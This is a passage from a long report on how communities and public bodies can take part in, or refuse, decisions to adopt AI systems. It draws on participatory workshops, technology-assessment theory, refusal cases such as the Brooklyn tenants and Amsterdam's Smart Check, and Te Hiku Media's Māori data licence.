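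The final diagram had seven loops. In one, paying for treatment makes a family poorer and so less willing to seek more. In another, stigma leads to mistreatment, and fear of mistreatment keeps people with mental illness isolated, so their neighbours rarely meet them and learn nothing that might reduce the stigma. Trani and colleagues conclude that new mental health services would not be enough if poverty and stigma remained. Participants suggested working with families, mullahs, teachers and village elders, and training more specialists.

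The study ended with diagrams, not a simulation, and did not measure whether more people later received care. The researchers took the problem from their own earlier evaluation of the programme. Nobody with a mental illness took part, partly because the researchers hesitated to involve vulnerable people in an exploratory study. They acknowledge that this biased the results. For example, participants hardly discussed counselling. One participant called raising awareness "the easiest intervention", and the programme's outreach workers already did this for disabled people in general. That view may have been right, but people can favour a familiar tool whether or not it involves computers.

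### Has an AI project used the method?

Researchers have used community-based system dynamics to study AI, but no published project seems to have used it to let a community decide whether to build an AI system. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest project. Its three organisers held four monthly video calls with people who had attended a conference of Data for Black Lives, an American network concerned with data and Black communities. Eight participants joined at least one call.

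The organisers had proposed a graph of how accurately an algorithm detects an illness. On the first call, participants chose instead to graph the share of people with the illness who receive effective treatment. Early versions of the model had prompted the question "Where are the people?" Few projects that start from a tool would have let participants change the problem this way.

The group's simulation covered screening, treatment, trust in medicine and the memory of deaths that people blamed on poor care. A 15% increase in screening raised the share of Black Americans who received treatment by only about 2%, because the algorithm still missed cases and treatment was no easier to get. In the simulation, distrust also hid the algorithm's errors, because people who distrusted doctors were less likely to come back after a missed diagnosis, so nobody discovered the mistake. The algorithm therefore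 seemed to work better for Black patients than for white patients when it worked worse.

These results follow from the group's assumptions, some of which came from personal experience. For instance, the group assumed that people take twice as long to forget a death as a successful treatment. It tested more screening, publicity for good experiences and more training data for the algorithm. Better insurance coverage and more available treatment are two of the most obvious remedies without AI. Both factors were in the model, but none of the published tests changed them, even though participants had moved the problem away from the algorithm.

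Google, where one of Kuhlberg's co-authors worked, continued to develop the approach. In *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI*, Martin (2023) reports that community groups have learned the basics and begun drawing loops within two hours. He also describes a related way of organising knowledge about society. Developers at Google's technology incubator used it to prepare data and evaluate the model for Perspective API, which rates how toxic online comments are, after they had already decided what to build.

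### The Learning Futures Workshop

Loop diagrams help people to explain how an institution works now. Chang and Dudy's workshop aims to stop them from taking the institution for granted. It follows four principles:

1. Treat the rules of an institution as human inventions. Pupils can see this more easily by looking at life outside school or imagining a fantasy world.
2. Treat AI as a means to an end.
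3. Let people imagine tools without asking whether anybody could build them, and look for an approximation later.
4. Accept contradictions. A pupil may want to abolish grades and also want help getting better ones.

Chang and Dudy do not say how many pupils took part or how many shared the ideas they describe, and they report no change in any school. Chang, Wong and colleagues (2024) give a fuller account in *Co-design Partners as Transformative Learners*. In April 2022, 15 young people of colour from the San Francisco Bay Area took part for three eight-hour days and were paid $18.50 an hour.

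On the first day, the pupils discussed their experiences of working with others and visited a student house that its residents ran as a cooperative. On the second, they spent 45 minutes building ideal places for learning out of feathers, popsicle sticks and toy dinosaurs. The facilitators asked them to think about the purpose of each place before its tools. The facilitators introduced AI only after this exercise, in a short lecture that used a crime-prediction system to explain how models can be biased. Experts then told the pupils which of their imagined tools might soon be possible. On the third day, the pupils considered how these tools would fit into their own schools and filmed messages to school leaders.

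One group built a "Dreamcatcher", a dome with feathers that collected people's dreams and helped them understand one another. Another made a nest where people could share ideas without being judged. A third invented a game show in which teammates succeeded by helping each other thrive. Chang and Dudy also describe a tool that brought the pupils' dreams to life while they spoke. The pupils worried that their schools would not accept dreaming, because classrooms were for work. Encouraged by the facilitators, they imagined a classroom for both dreaming and work, so the final vision was not entirely their own.

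The researchers had run an earlier workshop in a different order, with AI introduced in the first two days. *Engaging Youth in Envisioning Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms* (Chang, Philip and colleagues, 2022) describes this five-day online workshop, held in 2021 with 30 young people who were paid $300 each. After the introduction, several participants proposed systems to keep *other* pupils from "goofing off", or to pair pupils who had good grades with those who had poor ones. When the facilitators asked how they would feel about an AI that kept them on task themselves, they called it intrusive, and one predicted that somebody would "smack" a bossy machine. A short focus group might have recorded only that pupils wanted AI to monitor the class.

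The researchers concluded that they had not given participants enough chance to examine what was wrong with schools. In the later workshop, pupils visited the cooperative and built their ideal places before the facilitators introduced AI. The pupils examined their own schools the day after. Their ideas looked less like ordinary classroom software. This supports introducing AI later, but the workshops also differed in other ways. The second took place in person with half as many people, six of whom already knew the facilitators from past events on racial justice, technology and schools.

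### Does the workshop pass its own test?

The facilitators did not mention AI until the second day, but they had advertised the event as an AI workshop and chosen the 15 participants for their enthusiasm about AI. A pupil who wanted smaller classes and no more software would have had little reason to apply. One of the workshop's stated aims was also to work out how AI might help realise the pupils' hopes. Chang, Wong and colleagues say that they chose AI because of the facilitators' expertise and interest, and that their method would work for other subjects.

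The grants also suggest that Chang and Dudy's criticism of technocentric co-design came out of a programme whose purpose was to develop classroom AI. Their paper acknowledges three awards from the US National Science Foundation. The report on the 2021 workshop acknowledges two of them, and a government record for *Engaging Youth in Envisioning Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms* lists the third. The National Institute for Student-AI Teaming, founded in 2020 to develop and study AI for collaborative learning, ran the workshop. The University of Colorado Boulder lists Chang and Dudy's paper among the institute's publications.

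The workshop still gave pupils more freedom than a typical tool-first project, because they could decide what a tool was for before anyone discussed what AI could do. The institute also studies how to involve young people, so it could have published a finding that the pupils wanted no AI. But the workshop is at best a borderline case by Chang and Dudy's definition, since the organisers invited the pupils because of AI, even though they let them set the purpose of a technology.

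### Dreaming without limits

Setting feasibility aside removes an easy way for researchers to veto ideas. If an expert tells a pupil in the first ten minutes that AI can't do something, the pupil will probably drop both the idea and the need behind it. Because the facilitators waited to discuss feasibility until the pupils had built their worlds, they could ask what a tool was for and then look for another way to serve that purpose.

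People may want to consider some limits while they define the problem. The older Chicago residents whom Harrington and colleagues worked with found it useless to brainstorm as if money didn't matter. It makes sense to postpone discussing technical limits, which are mostly the experts' concern. Participants know far more about limits of money and permission, so organisers should let them decide when to discuss those.

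Technical limits can also disappear quickly. In 2022, Chang and Dudy wrote that the pupils' dream tool was not yet directly feasible but that generative models might soon support it. *WeDesign* (2025) described workshops in which residents used an image generator to picture public spaces. They took turns suggesting words for the prompt, with help from an AI specialist in each group, and had to negotiate over whether seating, planting or access for disabled people mattered most.

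In 2026, a class could build a simple version of the Dreamcatcher by connecting speech recognition to a fast image generator, which would show pictures within seconds of a pupil speaking. Unlike the Dreamcatcher, it would show only what pupils chose to say. One pupil wanted dreams kept safe "in the feather instead of the cloud", and a school could come close to that by running an open model on its own computer. The pupils' worry about whether schools would accept dreaming is harder to solve, because faster image generation would not make time for it in the timetable.

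### Residents set the problems in Ocean View

*Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that gave residents of Ocean View, a low-income township in Cape Town, a large say in which problems AI should address. The researchers worked with a local youth arts organisation, and two of its leaders helped plan and run the three full-day workshops and co-authored the paper. *Community-driven data science practices* (Barreda, Diaz Eaton and colleagues, 2026) also has both community members and researchers as authors, who write about their own partnerships. Shared authorship avoids one of the burdens that Pierre and colleagues describe, in which academics get the credit for a community's work.

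At the first workshop, in October 2024, residents tried several AI tools and discussed what AI meant to them. Local artists helped with a robotic dance, a rap and a painting. Some participants already used AI in teaching or in looking after clients, but cost was a serious concern, and one participant asked, "R50 towards the robot or R50 towards bread?" At the second workshop, groups imagined a secure home, an app for education and jobs, and a system for recycling water.

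At the final workshop, in February 2025, residents listed problems in Ocean View and designed two systems to address them. AlvinBot would work offline and help people write CVs, study and find free information. Dinges would translate between languages, explain government services and give directions in places that ordinary maps leave out. It would work in Afrikaaps, which most participants spoke at home and which they said was missing from AI systems. An outside team might have thought of a CV generator, but it could easily have built one that needed the internet and worked only in English.

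The facilitators at that workshop asked, "what-if we design an AI system to help solve them?" Some of the problems might be solved without AI. Ocean View has one high school, for example, and participants said that many pupils drop out to earn money for their families. An online school might help some of them, but a grant to their families might help more. The farming group wanted to water crops with used dishwater and included an AI-powered filter in its design, although an ordinary filter, a tank and some pipes could probably meet most of that need.

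Oluwatuyi and colleagues acknowledge that they made AI the focus, and recommend asking more open questions in future so that participants aren't guided towards technology. A Google grant for "Society-Centered" AI funded the work. Residents therefore chose the problems and the conditions that a useful system would have to meet, but not whether the response should involve AI. The chatbots and a language model for Afrikaaps are still to be built.

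### Time, cost and unfinished decisions

| Project | Time with participants | Participants | Result | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trani and colleagues | Seven sessions | 14 | A diagram with seven loops | Which remedies the organisation would adopt |
| Kuhlberg and colleagues | Four calls of 90 minutes | 8, plus 3 organisers | A simulation with three policy tests | Whether anyone in healthcare would act on it |
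| Chang, Wong and colleagues | Three days of eight hours | 15 | Imagined tools and messages to schools | Whether schools would make room for the ideas |
| Oluwatuyi and colleagues | Three days of six to seven hours | 24, then 18, then 12 | Designs for two AI systems | Who would pay for the systems and run them |

Drawing loops takes little time, but simulation requires specialists. Kuhlberg and colleagues' organisers held about two planning calls for every community call and built the model themselves in longer sessions. Participants discussed each new version, but the organisers chose most of the equations. A group that only needs to find a forgotten remedy, such as a longer loan, could stop at the diagram. Simulation is more useful when people disagree about which remedy would work.

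The workshops need less technical skill but more of people's time. The 15 pupils would have earned $444 each for all three days, or $6,660 in total. Ocean View's participants got about $18 for attending all the workshops and $12 in phone credit for trying the AI tools, for up to 21 hours of their time. Prices are lower in South Africa, but attendance still halved, mainly because of caring responsibilities and irregular work. Higher pay might have let some participants stay.

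Loop diagrams suit problems that keep returning despite repeated fixes. Imagining an ideal place is more useful when people are so used to an institution that they ask only for small improvements. Neither method settles conflicts of interest. For example, the housing association's tenants could draw a loop in which late rent leads to a fee, the fee leaves less money for next month's rent, and that payment is late too. They would quickly see that dropping the fee breaks the loop, but the association would still have to agree to give up the income.

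## How can the choice not to use AI stay open?

The housing association's tenants may want it to drop the late fee. The association will find that harder to consider once it has signed a five-year contract for software that predicts who will pay late. Long before AI became common, researchers were asking when to make decisions about a technology. Much of their work belongs to science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies influence each other.

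### Early ignorance, late costs

David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it or do without it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, companies, laws and habits have adapted to it, so change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol. Oil companies and car makers had designed fuels and engines around the additive for decades, so removing it meant changing both.

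The association would face Collingridge's dilemma on a smaller scale:

| Time | What the association knows | What stopping would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | The seller's figures from other landlords | Saying no |
| After six months | Rent officers' complaints that the scores are wrong for tenants with new jobs | Breaking the contract |
| After three years | Which tenants it wrongly threatened with eviction | Breaking the contract and replacing the rent officers it dismissed |

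Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Suppose the software is equally likely to bring the association and its tenants $100,000 a year or to cost them $100,000 a year, and nobody can tell which until it has run for a year. If the association can't leave the five-year contract, the result is a gain or a loss of $500,000, and the expected value is zero. If it can stop after the first year for $50,000, the bad outcome costs only $150,000, and the expected value rises to $175,000. But if stopping costs $300,000, the expected value is only $50,000.

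Switching off the software may be easier than replacing the knowledge of tenants that rent officers took with them when they left. An association that wants to be able to stop using the software should therefore keep employing its rent officers for at least the first year, even if it bought the software to save on their salaries. The calculation also treats the association and its tenants as one party, but a tenant who loses her flat because of a wrong score doesn't get it back when the association cancels the contract.

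### Moving the discussion upstream

Another response to the dilemma is to start public discussion earlier. James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis argued for this in *See-through Science* (2004), a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos. The year before, the British government had held a national debate on genetically modified crops, but by then companies had already developed the crops and field trials were under way. Wilsdon and Willis wanted "upstream" engagement, which would begin while scientists and funders were still setting their priorities. They also wanted the discussion to go beyond risks, so that people could ask who needs a technology, who will control it and why nobody is developing a different one.

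General-purpose AI is well past that stage, but each new use of it involves new commitments. The housing association can still hold an upstream discussion before it asks companies for quotes, even if the model in their software is years old.

Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers and policy advisers developed in the 1980s, continues the discussion throughout development. Developers work with users, regulators and critics, and alter the design as they learn. In earlier forms of technology assessment, experts mostly forecast a technology's effects and reported to politicians. In a 1997 review of the constructive approach, Johan Schot and Arie Rip described three strategies. A government can set a standard that existing products fail to meet, which forces companies to invent better ones. Partners can try a technology in a small protected setting before it spreads. Or somebody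 can set up regular meetings where developers have to face other people's expectations.

The association could use one block of flats as a protected setting, where tenants and rent officers review the scores every month for half a year. They would learn about the software while it was still easy to stop. But constructive assessment aims mainly to improve technologies, and somebody is usually already building one when people join. Unless the tenants and rent officers can also end the trial, they are in much the same position as participants in tool-first co-design.

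Early engagement can also help win public acceptance of a technology. The British government adopted the idea of upstream debate in its 2004 ten-year plan for science, partly because public scepticism might otherwise hold back technologies that were ready for use. Judged by that aim, a debate succeeds when people stop objecting. In France, protesters disrupted a series of official public debates on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, complaining that the state had already committed itself to the field. Their slogan was "Participer, c'est accepter" ("to participate is to accept").

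The protesters' slogan goes too far, since some people join a debate in order to oppose something. Still, anyone invited can reasonably ask the organisers which decision is still open and what would persuade them to decide against the technology. If the organisers can't answer, the meeting is probably about getting people to accept the technology, however early it takes place.

### Who chooses the question?

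In 2007, the sociologist Brian Wynne drew attention to the difference between invited and uninvited participation. An organisation that invites the public to discuss a technology usually decides what the discussion is about. People who participate uninvited raise their own questions, often through protests, lawsuits or local campaigns.

Wynne's earlier research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, shows why the second kind matters. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, government scientists expected restrictions on selling contaminated sheep to last about three weeks. On some farms they lasted for decades. The farmers began to ask whether some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, which had had a serious fire in 1957. Officials had attributed all of it to Chernobyl, but Wynne reported that later measurements traced only about half of the radioactive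 caesium to the accident.

A large consultation before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 is an example of invited participation. The consultation platform Make.org and four partners asked the public, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). The 11,661 participants submitted 649 proposals and cast 121,325 votes. One popular group of ideas, with 86% agreement, was to monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society. People could therefore ask for limits, but somebody who wanted the government to spend its AI budget on nurses would have had to present this as an idea for shaping AI.

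Gourlet, Ricci and Crépel (2024), in *Reclaiming artificial intelligence accounts*, let participants in France work out for themselves what was at stake. They argue that participation usually means either debating AI's risks in public or helping to design systems. In both, somebody else has normally defined the problem. They looked for people who worked with AI in some way and were already trying to change something that troubled them about it. Of the 56 people they approached, 25 took part, including a journalist, a union worker and a researcher who was also an activist.

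The inquiry began with two-hour conversations in which each person described how AI had entered their working life. The researchers then collected more than 1,000 documents related to these stories, such as laws, blog posts and a certificate from an online course. At a second meeting, participants picked documents from a wall of printouts and used them to explain what worried them and what they had tried to do about it. The researchers edited 62 hours of video into 19 short films and deliberately kept the disagreements in. Each film is about one *souci*, a French word that combines care and concern.

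The participants questioned problems that other people had defined for them. The union worker said that management readily discussed algorithmic bias but avoided subjects such as how the system would change people's work. Some participants wanted better tests of AI systems, while others thought testing was a way to make the systems seem normal. A third group wanted solutions that did not rely on computation. At one workshop, somebody asked whether the others would press a button to permanently shut down every AI project, good or bad. The only concern all 25 participants shared was the lack of democracy or participation in how AI develops.

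However, all of them were AI practitioners in a broad sense. A tenant with a risk score and no professional interest in AI would probably not have been invited. The researchers also chose the participants and edited the films, and the discussions were not tied to any decision about a particular system. The study is a good example of how to start a discussion about whether to use AI, but it gave participants no more power to stop an AI system than they had before.

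### Working on the alternative too

Gautam argues that co-designing an AI system can make AI seem inevitable, even when the designers are critical of other AI systems. A group that spends three evenings improving an AI assistant ends up with a detailed plan for an assistant and no alternative to compare it with. The work also gives participants a stake in the result. The group may never discuss some problems with how an organisation runs, because it is busy with problems that software can solve.

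Gautam therefore proposes that participants explore alternatives without AI alongside the AI system. They may still choose AI, but they will have a clearer idea of what it adds. He also suggests that participants question whether efficiency and scale are the right measures of success, and that they list the human work a system depends on. A "labor accountability card" would record how many people labelled the data, for how many hours and under what conditions. It could also cover the work of adapting to the system. He gives the example of Danish clinicians who had to record patients' data in a new way for an AI system, although their existing records were good enough for their own purposes.

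Gautam's paper makes an argument but does not test whether co-designing AI changes what people believe about it. Co-design may sometimes have the opposite effect, since the San Diego residents described earlier used their mock-ups to criticise the use of public data. But they already had an organisation and a complaint. People who come to a workshop without either are more likely to take the system's existence for granted.

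Alternatives to AI need resources as well as a place on the agenda. A software company will give the housing association a free demonstration and a polished plan, but nobody has a similar commercial reason to promote a later rent day. To compare the options fairly, the association could give each the same preparation time and trial budget, and ask a manager with authority over tenancy agreements to work on the rent-day change. It could then try both for three months in similar blocks of flats.

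Designers can also rule out a tool before anyone gets that far. Papers on human-computer interaction traditionally end with "implications for design", a custom that Eric Baumer and Six Silberman played on in "When the Implication Is Not to Design" (2011). They proposed three questions, which apply to the rent software as follows:

1. Could a simpler or non-technological approach work as well? Moving the rent day might prevent more late payments than predicting them.
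2. Could the technology do more harm than the problem it addresses? A tenant who pays four days late causes little trouble, but a high risk score could affect how staff treat her for years.
3. Does the technology solve the problem itself, or a version of it that a computer can handle? The software predicts late payment, while the tenants' problem may be that they don't have enough money.

The third question covers much of what critics later said about proxies, and all three would help a team avoid the solutionism trap. Baumer and Silberman wanted their field to accept a well-argued decision not to build something as a proper research result. Few researchers can build a career on such decisions because of the publishing pressures described earlier.

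### What should an agency ask before it builds?

Governments have begun to recognise the same choice. The National Academies' *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025) lists whether to adopt AI at all among the decisions American officials face. Agencies that skip this decision can do a lot of damage. Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detection system for more than two years before realising that over 90% of the cases the system flagged were false.

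*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) provides questions for agencies to discuss before anyone builds or buys a proposed AI system, so that they can decide earlier whether to use it. The researchers contacted 19 American public agencies with human services departments, and four took part. At least one had already abandoned an AI tool. Between November 2022 and June 2023, the researchers worked with 32 people: 7 agency leaders, 7 developers and analysts, 7 frontline workers and 11 advocates from three community groups.

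Each participant first suggested questions that an agency ought to discuss, and saw other people's suggestions only afterwards. The researchers sorted and reworded the questions between sessions and then asked later participants to check them. The result was 132 questions in four groups:

| Subject | Number of questions | Example, in shortened form |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | What evidence is there that the problem exists and that technology could help? |
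| Society and law | 38 | Can the people affected take legal action? |
| Data and modelling | 18 | Has the meaning of the data changed over time? |
| Organisation and oversight | 24 | Who will monitor the tool, and how does this team compare with the ideal one? |

One of the questions about goals is particularly useful against a tool-first proposal: if the tool worked perfectly, what new problems would it cause elsewhere? A developer in the study described a case where asking this would have helped. Managers wanted a model to find fraud among people nobody suspected. Besides producing false accusations, the model would have sent investigators more cases than they could handle.

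The process has four stages. A facilitator chooses the subjects and the people to invite, the group discusses a selection of questions, and the facilitator writes a report with a recommendation and the main arguments against it. The agency then publishes the report, holds public meetings and says how it will respond to concerns. The group doesn't have to agree. Participants thought it was unrealistic to force a consensus and more useful to find out where people disagreed most strongly.

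The current version is for agency staff, so community members mostly see the discussion only after it has led to a recommendation. That is earlier than usual, but they can still face the problem one advocate described, where "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created". Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge this limit and want to develop a version that includes community members. The discussion also starts from a proposed AI tool. An agency can decide against the tool, but answering the 132 questions won't by itself give it a worked-out alternative.

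It is also unclear how well the process works. The four agencies planned to try it, but no trial results seem to have appeared. In December 2025, the project's website, *Situate AI Guidebook*, still described the first version as a work in progress. A useful trial would count how many proposals agencies dropped or replaced, and compare that with the number at similar agencies that used their ordinary procedures. Even good questions may have little effect when the pressure comes from outside the agency. *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) examined how power relations affect agencies' decisions about AI and found that outside organisations strongly influence those decisions.

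### How people stop AI systems

None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let participants rule out AI, so examples of refusal must come from elsewhere. Scholars of refusal study decisions by communities, workers or designers not to take part in, build or accept something. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin argued in 2016 that medical ethics puts a lot of emphasis on informed consent and too little on "informed refusal". Consent means little if people lose something when they say no. Jonathan Zong and Nathan Matias later suggested comparing refusals by who decides, whether they act before or after harm occurs, how much they can change, and what they give up by refusing.

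The Brooklyn tenants mentioned earlier did well on all four. In 2018, the owner of Atlantic Plaza Towers asked New York State's housing regulator for permission to install facial recognition at the entrances. Because the flats were rent-stabilised, the owner needed this approval and tenants could formally object. More than 130 did so in 2019, with help from legal aid lawyers, and the owner dropped the plan that November. The tenants acted together, before anything was installed, and kept their homes. The approval process gave them time to organise and a chance to influence the decision. But they also attracted a lot of press coverage, so it is hard to tell how much the formal objection achieved on its own.

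Most publicly known AI systems that organisations abandon have already been deployed. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) found 91 abandoned systems in a database of AI incidents and controversies. Organisations had stopped 85% of them after deployment and only 5% at the proposal stage. Objections or advice from outsiders, users or staff contributed to about half of the decisions (the paper gives both 45 and 48 cases). Much of this input was uninvited, in Wynne's terms, and it often came as public anger on social media, criticism from civil rights groups or investigations by journalists.

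The database records public controversies, so it will miss most proposals that an organisation quietly dropped after talking to people. Chappidi and Singh therefore surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects. Most had ended before deployment, usually because of technical difficulties, a lack of money or expertise, or changed priorities. Few respondents knew of any formal process for deciding whether to build an AI system. One said a client had "favored an AI-integrated solution first" despite warnings about errors.

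In two European cases, governments abandoned algorithms after both objections and practical failures. Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that an advisory council that included welfare recipients opposed it. The city tested the model on real applications in 2023 anyway, and gave it up when the results were biased and no better than before. In France, the justice ministry announced an algorithm in 2020 for assessing injury compensation. Several associations challenged it in court and lost. Gourlet and colleagues recount that the ministry later abandoned the project because it lacked the staff and technical resources.

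In both cases the critics got the result they wanted, but not because anyone was obliged to listen to them. If the Amsterdam model had performed well, the city would probably have kept it, even though the council's objection to scoring people at all would still have applied.

### Putting refusal on the record

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that official records make objections like these easy to lose. They studied 22 documents about three American systems and describe a "legibility trap", in which agencies record participation in forms they can count and process, such as the number of meetings or the themes of people's comments. A request for better data security fits these forms, but a demand not to deploy the system usually doesn't.

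In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare officials use a model that scores the risk of maltreatment when somebody reports a family. The county described community engagement as a priority and listed six meetings about the project. The outsiders it named were mostly professionals, such as service providers and a judge. None of the documents list affected families as participants. Other researchers had found that families objected to the model treating poverty as a sign of danger, but Pandey and Saxena found no official record that anyone considered this objection.

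Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or a council vote. Residents later told the council that the technology was racially biased and that the city was using it on a mostly black population. A councillor who supported the contract answered that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that this answer treated an objection to the whole system as one preference among several, which the council could override.

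Oakland, California, goes furthest towards protecting the choice. Its council may approve new surveillance technology only after considering advice from a citizens' privacy commission and deciding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Approval therefore requires consultation, as it did for the landlord in Brooklyn. But the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents they had asked for. Detroit passed a similar law in 2021, but it made an exception for emergencies and let the police define them.

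Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases to illustrate different versions of the problem, so their study can't show how common it is. Documents can also show what officials left out without showing why. A councillor may understand an objection and still reject it. Agencies could still easily improve their records by adding a line to the consultation summary form for people who oppose any version of the system, with their reasons and the agency's answer. This wouldn't oblige the agency to agree, but a journalist or a court could later see that it had known about the objections.

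### What does a refusal cost?

Refusing AI can mean giving up something valuable. An ethics review that Allegheny County commissioned found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate predictive tool. If better predictions would protect children, refusing the tool would also harm some children, who have no more say in the decision than the families it scores.

The argument is sound, but it only compares one way of predicting with another. A county could instead spend the money on childcare or rent support for families under strain, which might protect more children than a better prediction. However accurate the model is, officials still have to decide whether to treat poverty as a warning sign. The model was also not obviously fairer than the staff. Pandey and Saxena cite a study in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation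 rates of black and white children, which workers reduced to 9% by using their own judgement.

The loss from refusing AI therefore depends on what happens instead. Suppose staff at the hospital that was choosing between a model and another respiratory therapist miss 100 breathing tests a month. For $120,000 a year, the hospital could either buy a model that sends reminders and prevents 40 of these omissions, or hire a therapist who prevents 30. If it rejects the model and hires the therapist, patients get 10 fewer tests a month than they would with the model. If it does neither, they get 40 fewer.

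Suppose the model costs only $12,000. The same money would pay for a tenth of a therapist's time, which would prevent about 3 omissions a month, so patients would miss 37 more tests a month if the model were rejected. As AI becomes cheaper and more capable, such cases will become more common, and the argument for spending the money on staff instead will weaken. Opponents will need to argue from the system's harms, or from things that the number of tests leaves out, such as the time a therapist spends calming a frightened patient.

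It also matters whether people can refuse individually. A patient who doesn't want software to transcribe her appointment can ask the doctor to take notes, and the next patient can still use it, so there is little reason for anyone to decide for everybody. Facial recognition at the entrance to a block of flats is different, because a camera that scans one tenant scans her neighbours too. Some of them may have wanted it for their safety. A collective refusal would deny them that, just as installing the camera would subject other tenants to scanning they don't want, so the decision should follow a fair procedure and not just the loudest objection.

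A refusal often isn't permanent. Chappidi and Singh excluded many systems from their count because organisations had brought them back. Malta, for example, stopped a video surveillance programme and appointed a new board for it years later. Repeated proposals can wear down opponents, because a supplier has to win only once. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions under which they would reconsider an abandoned system. The hospital could say that it will look at the model again in two years if another hospital has shown that patients spend less time on ventilators with it, and that the supplier need not contact it before then.

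## What changes when a community controls the money, the data or the system?

A community that refuses a system may soon face another proposal, because somebody else still decides what to propose. Control over money, data or software lets people do more than refuse. If the housing association's tenants held its budget for reducing late rent, they could spend it on an adviser, the cost of moving the due date or rent software. If they held only the payment records, they could withhold those records from a software company, but they couldn't hire the adviser. If they ran the software, they could change what it predicts or switch it off, but they would also have to fix it when it broke.

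### A say in who gets the grant

Not-Equal, a British research network on social justice and the digital economy, involved members of the public in awarding its grants. As Johnson and Crivellaro explain in *Creating a community panel to review HCI research proposals*, teams of academics and outside partners wrote grant proposals, and a panel of citizens reviewed the proposals' likely social impact.

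According to Not-Equal's *Opening research commissioning to civic participation*, the first panel wrote its own criteria: a good project should respond to a community's needs, lower the barriers to taking part in technology and services, and support community cohesion. Panellists scored each proposal out of ten on each criterion and added a written comment. The second round's panellists used the same criteria, and the organisers matched each panellist to projects that fitted their experience. Not-Equal's *Call for Collaborative Proposals* offered up to £40,000 each for as many as seven pilots of six to eight months in that round, so the panel helped to allocate at most £280,000.

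Panellists joined before the research had started and could help to prevent a project, which few participants in AI projects can do. But the network had already chosen the theme, and the research teams had chosen the problems. In the earlier food bank example, such a panel could have given the forecast a low score, but it could have funded a van only if somebody had applied for one. Lin and colleagues go further and call for charities to co-lead projects. Panellists also read only a project's title, tagline and statement of social impact, from which they could learn what a team hoped to achieve but probably not whether it had already chosen its tool.

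The main problem was the language of the proposals. Johnson and Crivellaro report that it confused and frustrated panellists, who felt shut out of research because nobody had made the effort to write for them. Panellists preferred accounts that admitted a technology could have bad effects as well as good ones. *Research users impacted as evaluators* (2026), a guide from CoARA, a coalition for reforming research assessment, recommends telling applicants who will be on the panel and helping them write for it.

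The choice of panellists matters too. ESMT Berlin (2025) describes a study in which more than 2,300 citizens assessed four real research proposals. They valued social impact and scientific merit, but their personal interests, income and education could influence their judgements. A panel of retired homeowners might therefore fund different projects from a panel of young tenants, even with the same criteria.

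A more recent panel had even less influence over the agenda. In 2026 the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, asked nine citizens to review eleven economics projects that had lost their federal grants or had them paused. The council says every project had already passed expert review, so the panel could focus on public benefit. The panellists could help save a project, but specialists had chosen all the research questions years earlier.

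A funder that wants communities to choose the problem has to accept applications for almost anything. The Community Fund of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, came close to this. *“Community Knows What Community Needs.” Inside CZI's Participatory Grantmaking Program*, a 2023 Inside Philanthropy article, described a fund with no set focus areas that supported organisations building a community's assets and power. These organisations could work on health, education or basic needs, so a food bank might have asked for a van. A panel reviewed the applications. No AI funder seems to have gone as far, perhaps partly because a funder equally willing to buy a van would no longer count as an AI funder.

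### Guardians of a language

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, controls the data behind its AI tools and sets the terms on which others use them. It is a charity that belongs collectively to five iwi, or Māori tribes. Birhane and colleagues recount that in 2018 Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, and that the community kept companies from getting the data.

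Te Hiku, a Māori radio station, wanted to automate transcription. With money from New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund and help from a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, it built Kaituhi, a tool that turns spoken Māori into text. A synthetic Māori voice followed, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. In 2019 the government awarded Te Hiku NZ$13 million for a larger platform, Papa Reo, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. The seven-year programme aims to help smaller Indigenous communities make their own speech tools. The work was about technology almost from the start, but Te Hiku chose the aim itself, as the typographers in UTOPIA did.

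Te Hiku doesn't simply publish its tools for anyone to use. Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License*, named after the Māori word for guardianship, argues that colonisation has stunted Māori people's ability to grow and innovate, and that they may lack the resources to benefit from public goods. Open access would therefore help others more and allow Māori to be "colonised digitally". The terms differ between products:

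- **Papa Reo's programming interface**, through which other software uses the speech models, stays under Te Hiku's guardianship. Kukutai (2024) notes that its licence forbids using it for surveillance, for tracking or to build collections of Māori language data.
- **Kaituhi** leaves each recording under the guardianship of whoever submitted it. In this version of the licence, Te Hiku Media lets those guardians decide whether their data may help to improve Papa Reo.
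- **Rongo**, a pronunciation app, works the other way round, and Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of all the data that users share.

Community control of data can still mean that an organisation decides for an individual. A learner who practises vowels on Rongo has to trust Te Hiku, whereas a family that transcribes a grandmother's stories keeps control of them.

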